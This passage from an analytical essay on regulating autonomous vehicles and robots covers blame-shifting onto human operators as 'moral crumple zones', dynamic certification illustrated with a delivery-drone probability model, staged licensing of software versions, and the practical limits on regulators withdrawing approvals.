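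Like the robots that ask for help, the scheme fails when a machine is confident but wrong. If the car mistakes the sideways sign for an advertisement, it will drive in without referring the decision. Referrals also take time, and a surge can overwhelm the person at the top. Gillespie recognises this problem and wants the system to monitor that person's workload, but the paper is a design analysis and includes no experiment with real teams.

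Gillespie's example of a robot that cares for an elderly person at home raises a further difficulty. The elderly person is the "Team Leader", the role that carries responsibility for the team's actions, while a healthcare provider leases out and maintains the robot. The elderly person can give the robot instructions but can hardly be expected to know whether its latest update is safe.

#### The moral crumple zone

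Someone in this position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes how a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

After the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone and was partly at fault, but Uber had chosen to rely on someone staying alert while the car did nearly all the driving.

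The British Act protects the user-in-charge from much of this risk. The drivers in London's Wayve cars do not have that protection, because they remain legally responsible while the software drives. Remote assistants could also end up in a moral crumple zone if their employer disciplines them for a wrong answer without asking whether the image was unclear or the question confusing.

#### Does sharing decisions make responsibility clearer?

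Sharing decisions during operation can make responsibility easier to trace, because it leaves a record of each question and answer. If the Leeds car had made the decision alone, investigators would have had to work out why its software did not follow the sign. With an assistant involved, they know what request the car sent, who replied and when.

But the last person to make a decision may not have had the most influence over it. The assistant had a few seconds and only the camera images to go on, while the engineers had months to decide which questions the car would send, what the assistant would see and whether the car should check the answer. Investigators can easily see the assistant's mistake in a log of the exchange, but the log contains little about the engineers' choices.

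Responsibility is unclear when each side can reasonably claim it relied on the other. The assistant may have assumed the car would stop if it detected barriers, while the engineers assumed the assistant would be right. Setting out what each is authorised to do would help, provided the company also records who decided this and why.

It therefore seems right to hold a company responsible first, as the Act requires, and to blame an individual only if they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. The "wholly caused" exception weakens this arrangement. If the responsible company and the operator are separate firms, the responsible company can avoid a fine by showing that the operator's failure was the only cause, so it has a reason to draw attention to the assistant's mistake and away from its own software.

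### Approving one use at a time

The Act allows the government to revise an approval but does not specify how officials should learn what to revise. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method in which regulators approve pairs of a use and a context, such as delivering parcels in a suburb, and change the list as evidence accumulates. The method resembles drug approval in the United States, where regulators first allow limited uses under careful oversight and then broaden them.

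Designers begin by describing the system's components, the contexts it should work in, what counts as success in each context, and the variations it must cope with. They can revise any of these during three stages of testing.

| Stage | Where it happens | What testers try to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early-phase | Laboratory or computer model | Whether the components work as intended, and which conditions might matter |
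| Transitional | Realistic conditions under close control | Where the system fails, including in difficult situations that testers choose deliberately |
| Confirmatory | Actual use within the approved pairs, with close monitoring at first | Whether the system is reliable and does what its users want |

Testers can return to an earlier stage whenever they learn something unexpected. They need to check what users want because a system can work as its engineers intended and still disappoint people who define success differently.

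#### A drone that may land on a robot

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone and a wheeled robot that deliver parcels in the same area. If the drone loses its wireless connection, it must land where it is, and it may end up in the same place as the robot.

At each step, the drone loses its connection with probability p₁, and once it is on the ground, it regains the connection with probability p₂. Both probabilities are unknown at the start, so the researchers treat them as variables in a parametric Markov decision process. In this type of model, each action can lead to several outcomes, and some of their probabilities are left as variables. Software then calculates the drone's best strategy, and its chance of delivering the parcel without an incident, for many values of p₁ and p₂.

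The designer might at first assume that both probabilities depend on signal strength and are equal. Under this assumption, the drone succeeds at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the designer returns to the early phase and treats them separately.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the drone makes five moves and may lose its connection once before each. While it is on the ground, the robot has a 2% chance of running into it at each step. If that does not happen, the connection returns with probability p₂. The chance of a collision during one landing is

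h = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98p₂),

and the chance of completing all five moves is (1 − p₁h)⁵.

| Setting | p₁ | p₂ | Collision risk per landing | Chance of a safe delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.9% | 99% |
| City, assuming equal probabilities | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.4% | 91% |
| City, after testing | 0.30 | 0.10 | 16.9% | 77% |

When the two probabilities are equal, a connection that fails often also returns quickly, so the chance of a safe delivery never drops below 90%. Among concrete buildings, the connection may fail often and return slowly. The drone then spends much longer on the ground in the robot's way, and the 90% minimum no longer applies.

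In the researchers' example, a regulator might allow the drone to operate only where p₁ is no more than 0.15. The suburb might qualify immediately, while the city might need more transmitters or a drone with a better radio. Another solution is to let the drone land on roofs. In the model, this makes the delivery safe whatever p₁ and p₂ are, so testers no longer need to measure them precisely. But the drone might have to wait on a roof a long time until the robot moves away, so the designer may need to add battery charge to the model.

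In this deliberately simple example, the model represents the streets as a grid and includes only one kind of accident, so it cannot show that the drone might land on a child. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that formal models can rest on wrong assumptions, and rely on real-world testing to correct them.

Their approved pairs are similar to the locations and circumstances in a British authorisation. The main difference is that they want certification to begin while designers can still change the system cheaply. They also expect testers both to explore where it fails and to confirm that it meets a standard.

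### Licensing machines like people

People also earn driving licences in stages. A learner drives under supervision, takes a test, and needs further qualifications to drive a lorry or a bus. Tate and colleagues' staged licences for autonomous systems would follow the same pattern.

Some regulators are already drawing on the way they assess human drivers. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, according to *Automated vehicles*. They plan to use these first in commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to compare automated lane-keeping systems with drivers good enough to start training as examiners.

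The analogy has limits. A short driving test works for people because the examiner can assume a lot about them. Someone who can merge onto a busy road can almost certainly tell a child from a bollard, but software might manage the first and fail at the second. A faulty software update can also make thousands of cars worse overnight. But experience from one car is evidence about every car that runs the same software in similar conditions, which isn't true of human learners. A licence should therefore apply to a particular version of the software, and a major update should return the software to an earlier stage.

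#### Letting the system check its own permission

Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) also proposes that the system carry out part of its own certification during operation. Unlike a manufacturer vouching for its own product, this approach has engineers prepare the safety argument in advance but leave some of its conditions for the system to check while it is running.

For example, the delivery drone might measure the signal along its route before each flight and check that a roof is free for an emergency landing. It would take off only if the signal was good and a roof was free. This could increase its usable autonomy, because it would otherwise be banned from flying in the city altogether.

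The result is only as reliable as the safety argument and the measurements. A strong signal at take-off does not rule out a dead spot behind a tower. The software that makes the checks can miss the same kinds of problems as a safety monitor and needs the same assurance. The people who approved the argument and its conditions must remain accountable for the result.

### Can regulators learn from early use without accepting too much harm?

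Early use exposes people to faults that nobody has found yet. Pedestrians and cyclists, unlike passengers, can't choose whether to take that risk. Volunteers in a drug trial give their consent, so the comparison with drug approval is less convincing. Insurance and redress orders can compensate people after an injury, but they do not prevent it.

Starting with a small fleet limits the harm. Suppose a car has an undetected fault that injures someone once every 2 million miles on average. The pilot fleet of 100 cars would cause about two such injuries a year, while 10,000 cars would cause more than 180. But the pilot would have a 16% chance of getting through its first year without any, and the regulator might then expand the service with the fault still in place. This is a good reason to look for difficult situations deliberately in simulators and on closed sites, as well as monitoring injury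 statistics.

Continuing approval also requires expert staff to analyse the data that the Act provides strong powers to obtain. If six companies each released an update every month and each review took 15 working days, the regulator would need about five full-time reviewers. If each update had to be reassessed separately in ten approved contexts, it would need about 50. The government can charge companies fees to cover its costs, but finding people with the right skills would still take time. A regulator without enough of them would have to rely on the companies' own analysis, as the FAA did with Boeing.

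Withdrawing an approval may be harder in practice than in law. Once a service is running, passengers may depend on it and investors may have spent billions on it. The company can also appeal. Stopping thousands of taxis at once could block the roads, although the Act lets the government delay the start of a suspension. In aviation, the FAA left the 737 MAX in service after the first crash, even though its own analysis predicted more accidents.

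Restricting an approval is easier than withdrawing it. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways without having to shut down the company's service in the cities. Regulators can do this when they approve each use and context separately. It would also help if approvals expired. The Act allows operator licences to expire and require renewal. If vehicle authorisations worked the same way, a company would have to show that its cars were still safe, even if the regulator had not found a reason to stop them.
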